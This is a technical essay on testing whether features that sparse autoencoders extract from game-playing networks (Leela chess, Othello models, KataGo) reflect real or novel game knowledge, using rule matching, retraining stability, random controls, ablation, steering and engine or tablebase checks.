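Suppose a feature fires whenever the player to move has a knight on its usual kingside square, which is f3 for White and f6 for Black. In a sample of positions, it fires 100 times with White to move and 100 times with Black to move. The rule "a white knight stands on f3" is true in 200 positions, but the feature fires in only 100 of them, all with White to move. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 50%, even though the feature is perfectly consistent.

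In Othello, linear probes were much more accurate when the labels took the current player's viewpoint. Singh and colleagues recount that probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had error rates above 20%. After other researchers changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", the error rate fell below 1% from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

Karvonen and colleagues also show a chess feature that fires for a knight on e2 in one game and on e7 in another, squares that look unrelated. The researchers suggest that the feature may represent an enemy knight on the e-file, one square in front of the enemy's back rank, which is e7 on White's turn and e2 on Black's. One can check for this by flipping the board top to bottom and swapping the colours whenever Black is to move, then scoring every rule again.

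### Notation, game phase and the network's output

Some features track information the network uses for its own bookkeeping. The chess model that Karvonen and colleagues studied reads a move such as "Nf3" one character at a time. After the "N" and the "f", the move is still incomplete, so there is no definite board to test a rule on. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by reading activations only at the full stop after each move number, but that would never fairly test a feature that fires in the middle of a move.

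Other features track the progress of the game. He et al. found some that record which player made the current move, which help one part of the network pick out the opponent's moves. Earlier work on Othello found neurons that fire at certain stages of the game, regardless of which moves were played. These neurons are useful for predicting legal moves because, for example, the corners only become playable after some time.

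In Leela's last layer, Lin and colleagues found a feature that fires on every square of the board when the network evaluates the position as winning for the player to move. Their rule for it, a predicted value above 0.8, had 89.9% precision and 41.6% recall. A similar feature for losing positions had a rule with 83.1% precision and 77.7% recall. Features like these can fire on positions that have nothing visible in common, so a player who looks for a shared pattern of pieces may not find one.

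These causes are easy to test for if the researcher saves each position with its move number, the player to move, the last character of text, and the network's preferred move and predicted value. The researcher can then treat each of these as another candidate rule.

### Unnamed shortcuts in Othello

Othello networks also contain real patterns that have no name, because no player would need one. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This shortcut applies only to that line of squares, not to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. Zhang cites a description of the network's method as "a bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of such shortcuts in place of one general procedure.

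Dictionary features are piecemeal in the same way. He et al. found one for a move on a4 that flips the disc above it, one for a move on c1 that flips the disc to its right, and another for a move on c1 that flips the disc to its upper right. A person would learn a single rule that covers every square and direction.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these patterns. For each of 48 squares away from the centre, they chose a three-square pattern that makes a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to it. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons matter for their own patterns, but in most positions something else keeps the move's probability from falling that far.

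Rules for the last move and for flipped discs, together with a search over combinations, will match many of these features. Zhang's list included both kinds of rule. In the first layer, 58.1% of the transcoder features had an F1 above 0.99. In the last layer only 1.8% did, although the majority still passed 0.90. So most features in the last layer come close to some combination of known rules without fitting it exactly, as one would expect from a large set of overlapping shortcuts. These shortcuts are not new knowledge of Othello, since they only approximate the rules of the game.

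### Features that stay uninterpretable

Some of Leela's features remained hard to interpret, including "dense" features, which are active unusually often. Besides errors in the replacement layers and people's limited grasp of whole-board patterns, Lin and colleagues give two other possible reasons. The network's computation may be inherently opaque, so that no way of dividing it into features would make every part understandable. A feature may also be one part of something that takes several dimensions to represent. A king's location, for instance, takes two numbers, its rank and its file, so a single direction could capture only part of it.

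Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many features each of the four reasons accounts for. The whole-board patterns that people fail to recognize could in principle include chess knowledge that people lack, but they could also include familiar ideas that are hard to spot in a handful of diagrams. Lin and colleagues found that many features were easier to interpret alongside the earlier features that activate them and the moves they promote. Tracing those connections takes more work than any of the checks above, but it can explain a feature even when the positions that activate it most strongly seem to have nothing in common.

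## How can one tell whether a feature belongs to the network or to the dictionary?

An unmatched feature can pass every check for missing rules, splits, viewpoints and bookkeeping and still be a by-product of training the dictionary (the autoencoder or transcoder). To test for this, researchers can retrain the dictionary, compare it with one trained on an untrained network, examine which parts of the network's activity it fails to reconstruct, and alter the feature to see whether the network's output changes. Except for some interventions in Leela, the evidence below comes from language models and artificial data, so the percentages may not apply to chess.

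### Retraining the dictionary

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. If a feature reflects something in the network, an autoencoder with a different seed ought to find it too.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tried this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, so only the seeds differed. An algorithm then gave every feature in one dictionary a single partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible on average. The measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions:

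$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|}$$

Each feature has one direction for reading its strength from the activations and another for adding its contribution back. Paulo and Belrose compared these directions across dictionaries using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared only if both of its directions matched the same partner in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

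In the small model, only 42% of features were shared between dictionaries trained from different seeds. In the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Training more autoencoders reduced the unshared fraction only slowly. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and directions in a large space almost never come that close by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one dictionary at random and found that no feature then had a partner at 0.7. They also checked that matched features fire on the same text. The median correlation between the strengths of matched features was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. Their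 dictionaries had 8,192 features for activations of 512 numbers, the same sizes as Karvonen and colleagues' larger chess dictionaries.

The share of stable features depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of autoencoder on the language model GPT-2. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, as Lin and colleagues' transcoders do. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate firing threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs.

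| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Explained variance | Features that return in at least 95% of runs | Features that return in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

The older penalty method gives the most stable features but reproduces the activations least accurately. TopK dictionaries become less stable when more features can be active at once. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable with 64 active, but only 3% with 256, when most of the dictionary had also stopped firing. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries, while *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% for a dictionary of only 15 features.

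The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activations. For one type of autoencoder, 2% of the features matched after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million, even though both dictionaries rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the full one. Accurate rebuilding therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's features would reappear in one trained on more data.

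Suitable training choices can reduce instability. With them, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reach an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries, and they argue in *Position* that researchers should make consistency a priority.

One extra run is too few to judge a particular feature. A feature that returns in 70% of runs will be missing from a single new run 30% of the time, but if there are five new runs, it will be missing from all five only about 0.2% of the time.

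A feature that recurs across runs is not a fluke of one random start, but it can still be an artifact, because every run uses the same training loss and so has the same biases. Absorption, for example, could leave the same gaps in a general feature every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the activations cannot reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. Castling moves both the king and a rook, so every run might produce a single feature for both movements even if the network has a direction for each.

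Changing the dictionary's size or training method gives a stricter test, because a bias of one method may not affect another. But if the feature doesn't reappear, the result is harder to interpret, because a larger dictionary may have split the feature into several. The researcher should therefore also look for a group of new features that together fire on the same positions.

### Unstable features that track something real

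Gerasimov and colleagues argue that a feature can fail the retraining test and still reflect something in the network. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but roughly 10% of features almost never reappeared. Longer training reduced that share to about 8%, where it levelled off. Paulo and Belrose reported lower figures, but they used other models and a stricter definition that also compared encoder directions.

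These unstable features pointed into much the same region of the activation space in every run, and that region had fewer dimensions than the one the stable features covered. Autoencoders may find the same important region but divide it up differently, just as two people can correctly describe every location on a flat map using different pairs of axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether confining features to a plane could make an autoencoder's results unstable between runs. They built artificial activations, each a list of 32 numbers, from 100 known features. They gave 80 of these features unrestricted directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, while features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Because all 100 features had been built into the data, discarding everything unstable would have removed real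 information. In chess, the two-dimensional location of a king might cause the same problem.

The experiment shows that this mechanism can cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. They also found that removing unstable features had much less effect than removing stable ones on how well the dictionary rebuilt the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted text. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable features, to compensate for those features firing less often. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

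### Untrained networks

Researchers can also train a dictionary on a network with random weights, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their baseline.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared features from trained and random language models of several sizes. A language model described each feature based on the text that activated it most strongly, and the researchers measured how well a model could use that description to recognize where the feature was active. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion learned numbers, features from the trained and random versions had similar scores. Scores fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the method does not give everything a high score.

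Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks produce such tidy features because text is already made of sparse parts. Suppose the input is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists which of many possible items are present, most of them zero, and $\mathbf{D}$ holds a direction for each item. A layer with random weights $\mathbf{W}$ turns this into

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

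The same few items are present, and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about it. This explanation leaves out the non-linear steps in a real network, which may even make the activations sparser.

Judging features by eye may not show whether they belong to the network or to the dictionary. A player who sees a pattern in the positions that activate a feature most strongly has learned that those positions have something in common, but a feature of an untrained network might look just as consistent. Leela receives the contents of all 64 squares as input, so a dictionary for an untrained Leela might well contain a feature for an enemy knight. Lin and colleagues' players compared features with neurons from the trained network, so their ratings don't show whether features from an untrained one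 would look as consistent.

Heap and colleagues found one difference between the features of random and trained networks. Those of random networks tended to fire on one word or a few in every layer, while those of trained networks responded to more varied text in later layers. Board games may also be easier to test, since Karvonen and colleagues' untrained chess network scored far below the trained one on coverage. Heap and colleagues note that useful chess concepts such as forks need not be rare the way particular words are.

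To apply this control to a single feature, a researcher has to compare the positions on which features fire, because directions in two networks aren't comparable. The invented feature from earlier fires on 300 of 10,000 positions. If some feature of the untrained network fires on almost the same 300, training the chess network wasn't necessary to produce the invented feature. If nothing in the control dictionary comes close, the feature probably depends on something the network learned, although the dictionary may still have drawn the feature's boundaries arbitrarily.

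Retraining the autoencoder can also reveal that a network is random. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic explanations could still score well.

### Partly random dictionaries

Another control restricts the dictionary and leaves the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of restricted autoencoder on ordinary language models. In the first, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the weights that determine when each feature fires were fixed at random values.

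A dictionary whose directions could move only slightly scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Even when the directions were completely fixed, the best single feature for a concept could be as good as the best one in a normal dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

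These dictionaries were still partly trained, however. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the weights that determine when the features fire were trained without restriction. Dictionaries with fixed directions had an explained variance of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a normal dictionary of the same type. So the study is a strong reason to distrust high scores on the usual tests, but weaker evidence that training the directions achieves nothing.

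### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

No dictionary reproduces the activations perfectly. Lin and colleagues report an explained variance above 0.6 for each of their replacement layers in Leela, with the lowest values for attention in the middle layers. So up to 40% of the variation in the worst layers could be missing from the features.

The part of a network's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can contain concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the TopK type recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. A rare chess idea could easily be absent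 from a dictionary that seems accurate overall.

Errors can also create strange features. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for some concept, but the concept's direction partly overlaps with those for "a knight on f3" and "an open file". The autoencoder can reduce its error by activating both features a little, even in positions with neither a knight on f3 nor an open file.

A common method of reviving features that stop firing early in training may add to the problem. Researchers add an extra loss that trains these features to reconstruct whatever the active features missed. Lin and colleagues used such a loss. The revived features might capture real concepts that the rest of the dictionary lacks, or they might just compensate for its errors.

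Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors autoencoders make when reconstructing activations. A weighted sum of the original activations could predict about half of the error, which suggests that it has a regular structure. Larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did. As dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, as one would expect if it contained features that smaller dictionaries hadn't learned yet. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size, and autoencoders trained on it produced less interpretable features. A larger dictionary might therefore recover some of the missing concepts, but probably not everything.

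The practical way to test a feature that matches no known human concept is to see whether it fires mainly in positions whose activations the dictionary reconstructs badly. If it does, it may be compensating for a feature the dictionary lacks. Accurate reconstruction where the feature fires rules out that explanation, but the autoencoder could still have divided the activations in a way that the network doesn't.

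### Ablation and steering in Leela

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the network's activations, and steering adds more of it or pushes the opposite way. Lin and colleagues do both with one formula:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

As before, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's strength and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and −2 replaces it with an equal contribution in the opposite direction. Because the formula starts from the network's real activation, it doesn't add the dictionary's reconstruction error.

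They applied this to a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. With search switched off, Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.75%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The checkmate depends on White's bishop on d3, which controls h7. Three attention features, in different layers, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7.

When Lin and colleagues blocked these features from using information from d3, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.35%. Steering against all three features with $\alpha = -2$ cut it to 0.7%. Removing any one feature had only a weak effect, apparently because the others carry much the same information. The cosine similarities between their directions ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs.

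In a second experiment, a black rook on f7 can't defend the h7 pawn because a black knight stands between them on g7. One of Leela's features marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and several later features connected with the queen's attack on h7 switched off.

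Both changes went in the direction expected from the features' proposed meanings. The rook experiment is especially informative because it started with a specific chess claim, that a defended pawn would spoil the checkmate, and also traced the effect through later features. But both results come from one position, chosen for a case study, so they can't show how reliably the features work elsewhere.

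### What a causal effect establishes

If steering a feature changes the chosen move, the network's output depends on something along that direction. The network need not treat the direction as a single unit. For small changes, the effect on an output is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ describes how strongly the output responds to a change in each activation. Suppose $\mathbf{u}_1$ is a direction that matters for the move, $\mathbf{u}_2$ is an unrelated direction at right angles to it that doesn't, and the dictionary has mistakenly merged them into $\mathbf{d} = (\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Steering along $\mathbf{d}$ still has $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, of the effect of an equal push along $\mathbf{u}_1$. The artifact passes the test because half of it is real.

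Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary can be useful for editing a language model even when its directions can barely change during training. They used dictionaries to change one fact in a model, such as a city's country, while leaving other facts about the city alone. On a combined score for both goals, normal dictionaries reached 0.72–0.74 in most settings. Dictionaries with random, fixed directions reached 0.57–0.62, and those whose directions could move slightly did as well as the normal ones or better.

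Another difficulty is that strong steering can push activations outside the range that the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example in which all normal activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal on its own.

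Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Others can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built small examples in which these pathways produce the behaviour the researcher expected, so the experiment appears to confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason.

This matters for the drop to 0.7% because, with $\alpha = -2$, Lin and colleagues both removed the bishop information and added its opposite, which may not correspond to any real position. They also pushed along three similar directions, so the changes could add up. A separate check on 100 positions is somewhat reassuring, since the effects of steering were close to proportional to $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, but it tested features individually. The smaller drop to 23.35% is better evidence of what the network normally does with the information from d3, though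 it may understate the bishop's importance if other features carry the same information.

In the rook experiment, the copied activation had a normal strength but did not match the position, where the knight still blocked the rook. A useful comparison would be to remove the knight, so that the rook did defend h7, and see whether the network changed in the same way. Lin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a pawn on g2 and found that removing the pawn and ablating its feature had similar effects.

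Researchers can also measure how unusual the altered activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions changed the length of the activations by no more than about 10%, which is within their normal variation. Similar disturbances at a neighbouring word had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption was unlikely to be the cause. In chess, the equivalent would be an equally large change to the activations at another square. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along the curved surface where normal ones lie, rather than in a straight line.

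### Combining stability and causal effect

| Returns after retraining? | Changes the output within the normal range? | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network has learned something along this direction and uses it | Work out what it means and whether it is correct |
| Yes | No | The network doesn't use the information here, other features duplicate it, or the training loss keeps producing the same artifact | Ablate similar features together, and test other positions and outputs |
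| No | Yes | The feature is an arbitrary slice of a region that the network uses, or a mixture containing something it uses | Study the group of features that covers the region |
| No | No | Probably an artifact, or too weak to study alone | Set it aside unless a group of features explains it |

A stable feature that shows no effect when ablated may still matter to the network. If Lin and colleagues had only ablated the three bishop features separately, any one of them might have seemed unimportant. A feature might also affect the network's evaluation of the position but not its choice of move, or matter only in endgames. The test should therefore cover many positions in which the feature is strongly active, and both of the network's outputs if it has two. If ablating a group of similar features still changes nothing, the network probably doesn't use the information they carry in those positions.

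An unstable feature with a clear effect should be less common, given how little the unstable features in GPT-2 mattered on average. When one appears, the researcher can compare dictionaries by checking whether a few features in each of the other runs together predict when it fires. If they do in every run, the information is stable even though the individual feature is not, and any new rule should describe what the group represents.

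## If the network uses a feature, does the feature express knowledge of the game?

A feature can reappear after retraining, and ablating it can change the network's moves, even if the feature misrepresents the game. Strong networks make mistakes, and the features that contribute to those mistakes are as real a part of the network as those that contribute to good moves. Before calling an unmatched feature a novel concept, a researcher therefore has to check whether it is accurate about the game as well as whether the network uses it.

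A network can also hold true information that it doesn't clearly use. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, trained linear probes on Leela's activations to predict the best line of play in chess puzzles. The probes found information about the opponent's replies. But when Cruz replaced the activations on the squares of those replies with ones from a slightly altered board, the change had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice of move.

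### A correct feature behind a bad decision

In the position from the previous section, Leela without search gives White's immediate checkmate on h7 a probability of only 28.8%. Lin and colleagues traced part of the problem to the feature that marks the player's own pawns and matches that rule perfectly. They ablated the feature on g2, where White has a pawn that plays no part in the checkmate. Separately, they removed the pawn from the board.

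| Move | Original position | Feature ablated on g2 | Pawn removed from g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | 28.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The feature is accurate, since there is a pawn on g2. The mistake is in how later layers use this information, because the queen gives checkmate with or without the pawn.

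Lin and colleagues propose that Leela puts too much weight on defence here. The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3, and ablating the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges on h3 by 37%, as if the queen were now unprotected and had to move. But steering directly against the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points. A second proposed route, through a feature for threats from an enemy rook, changed the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. Both effects are small compared with a rise of 62 points. The need to move the queen also can't explain why the other queen move, to d7, almost disappeared.

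One position can't show that the feature harms play in general, and a network that didn't detect its own pawns would presumably play much worse. To find out whether a feature helps, a researcher would have to ablate it in many positions and evaluate the moves with something other than the network.

### Go programs and circular groups

Go offers a clearer case of a strong program being wrong. Players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

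The adversarial program won 97.3% of its games against a version of KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large circular group of stones, then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

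Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone that broke the circle. The activations in KataGo's layer 25 were fairly similar for both positions. In layer 26, a few channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board, differed strongly. The same channels changed when KataGo's developer trained the network on circular positions. This links the channels to the mistake, although Wang and colleagues did not work out what the channels compute.

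Nobody has reported extracting a dictionary feature for this error. Such a feature might match no rule, recur in every dictionary and have a large effect on KataGo's moves, so a researcher could easily mistake it for a superhuman sense of which groups are safe.

The error has also been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

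| Defence | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written circular positions | 56% | 65,536 positions |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% | 65,536 positions |
| A vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 positions |

All three attackers exploited circular groups. The attacks varied in the size of the circle and the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a human defender, but a program that had learned to stop one version often lost to the next. Because the third defence failed too, Tseng and colleagues doubt that the network's design caused the weakness and consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays itself has an opponent with the same weaknesses, and if neither side can attack a circular group, their games will rarely reveal that it is in danger.

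### Chess with shuffled pieces

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each player's back rank at the start but keeps nearly all the other rules of chess. A general principle, such as the value of controlling the centre, should still apply in Chess960, while a pattern memorized from standard openings may not.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that learned to play from Stockfish's judgments. It has a rating of about 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. The researchers trained probes to recognize six concepts in its activations, using labelled positions from standard chess, and then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled. These are the results for their most accurate type of probe:

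| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The drops range from 4 to 11 percentage points, less than the 10–20% given in the paper's text. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. However, probes trained only on Chess960 positions averaged 72% on those positions, no better than the 74% for probes trained on standard chess. The Chess960 positions may be harder to classify, or 240 examples may be too few to train a good probe.

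Accuracy also fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". A simpler explanation is that the last layers mainly hold the chosen move, so a concept can fade once it has influenced the choice. Cruz suggests something similar for Leela, where information about future moves drops sharply in the last layer.

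How much playing strength a network loses in Chess960 depends on the opponent. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on moves chosen by Stockfish. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, its ratings were almost the same, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches both games the same way, while human opponents also lose the help of memorized openings in Chess960.

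A researcher could check whether an unmatched feature is still linked with good results in Chess960. If it is, the feature probably reflects something general. If not, it may still express knowledge of standard chess, since that includes facts about common openings.

### What the training data allow

An Othello network trained on random legal moves may learn something strategically useful, although its training doesn't reward strategy. Good Othello players try to keep many legal moves available to themselves and few to their opponent, and a network that predicts legal moves has to work out which moves are available. A feature that reflected the number of available moves could help predict the winner, even though the network never used it for that purpose.

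A network trained to predict human moves learns whatever makes those moves predictable. Suppose players at a certain level tend to recapture a piece automatically, even when a better move is available. A feature for this habit would improve the network's predictions, and players might have no name for it, but following it would make them play worse. A researcher can check whether the feature is better at predicting the moves people choose than at predicting good moves.

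Mészáros and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network trained on human games played better than any player in its data. The proposed explanation is that the network averaged out the players' errors and combined their different strengths. Such a network could combine familiar ideas in a new way, but it would still have learned from human moves.

Networks that learn from an engine or from self-play are better places to look for superhuman concepts. Those that learn from an engine learn judgments that nobody had to put into words, though they can also learn the engine's errors. Stockfish spent only 50 milliseconds on each legal move in the data that Mészáros and colleagues used.

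Self-play can go further because it doesn't depend on an existing player's judgment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go this way. Over 40 days it rediscovered the standard sequences of moves that people play in the corners, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. This is good evidence that self-play can produce new knowledge of a game, but the evidence is about moves, so a researcher would still have to show that a particular feature expresses some of this knowledge. Self-play can also teach a network mistakes, as it did with KataGo's mistake about circular groups.

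### Exact answers and engine verdicts

Endgame tablebases give the most reliable answers. As the Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* page explains, a tablebase records the result with best play, the number of moves to checkmate and the best move for each position it contains. A program fills in the table by working backwards from every possible checkmate, so the results don't depend on anyone's judgment.

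A researcher can use a tablebase to test whether the network uses a feature correctly. As an invented example, suppose Leela without search throws away a win or a draw in 2% of a set of endgame positions. If ablating the feature raises this to 5%, while equally large changes in random directions leave it near 2%, the feature helps Leela play correctly in those positions. If ablating the feature makes the errors rarer, it probably contributes to them.

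Chess tablebases cover only positions with very few pieces, so a feature for attacks on a castled king might never fire in them. Checkers databases cover much more of the game. In a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Wang (2023) trained a network on exact results from the databases of the checkers program Chinook and found that a small random sample was enough for high accuracy. One of the thesis's original aims was to extract features that people could understand. A network trained this way can still generalize badly, but it doesn't learn an engine's mistakes.

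In most chess positions, the researcher has to rely on an engine to judge moves. It's better to measure how much each move lowers the engine's evaluation than to count how often the engine ranks the move first. The count can mislead because many opening moves are about equally good. In Chess960 starting positions, for example, Mészáros and colleagues' network chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 23% of the time, but one of its top ten moves 89% of the time.

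An engine's evaluation is not proof either. KataGo would have rated its circular groups as safe even after searching millions of positions. Checking with a second engine helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Wang and colleagues' attacking program, without training against either, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. People then used the same strategy to beat several more. For chess, Stockfish is a reasonable check on Leela because it relies much more on search, but both could still make the same error.

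### Does the feature improve predictions?

A feature may seem useful because players win more often when it fires, but it could just be tracking something familiar, such as an extra pawn. To separate the two, a researcher can predict results from the known rules alone, and then from the same rules plus the feature:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \beta_g\, g(b) + \varepsilon$$

$$y = \beta'_0 + \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \beta'_g\, g(b) + \gamma\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + \varepsilon'$$

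Here $y$ is 1 if the player to move wins position $b$ with best play, and 0 otherwise. Each rule $g(b)$ is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the $\beta$s are fitted weights. The feature's strength is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, as before, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are the prediction errors. The weight $\gamma$ measures what the feature adds to the prediction once the rules are included. The researcher fits both regressions on one set of positions and compares their accuracy on another.

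In an invented example, the list has a single rule, "the player to move has an extra pawn". A researcher tests features A and B on separate samples of 10,000 endgame positions and records only whether the feature fires (1) or not (0) in each position.

| Extra pawn? | Feature fires? | Positions in each sample | Wins, sample for A | Wins, sample for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4,800 | 20% | 20% |
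| No | Yes | 200 | 20% | 35% |
| Yes | No | 4,200 | 60% | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 800 | 60% | 75% |

The player to move wins 52% of the positions where A fires and 39% of the others. For B, the figures are 67% and 39%. But A fires mostly when there is an extra pawn, and once the regression takes the pawn into account, $\gamma$ is zero. For B, $\gamma$ is 0.15, so the chance of winning is 15 percentage points higher when B fires, whether or not there is an extra pawn. With this many positions, the margin of error is about 3 points.

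Adding B to the regression raises the share of variation explained only from 18.0% to 18.8%. The increase is small because B fires in a tenth of the positions, so a rare but valuable idea could look unimportant by this measure. The researcher should also report $\gamma$.

The first regression has to make full use of the known rules, but it only adds up their separate effects, so it can't represent a familiar idea that depends on two rules being true together. A feature that tracked the combination would then seem to add something new. Decision trees, or another method that allows combinations, would give a fairer comparison. Both regressions should also include numbers such as the total value of each side's pieces.

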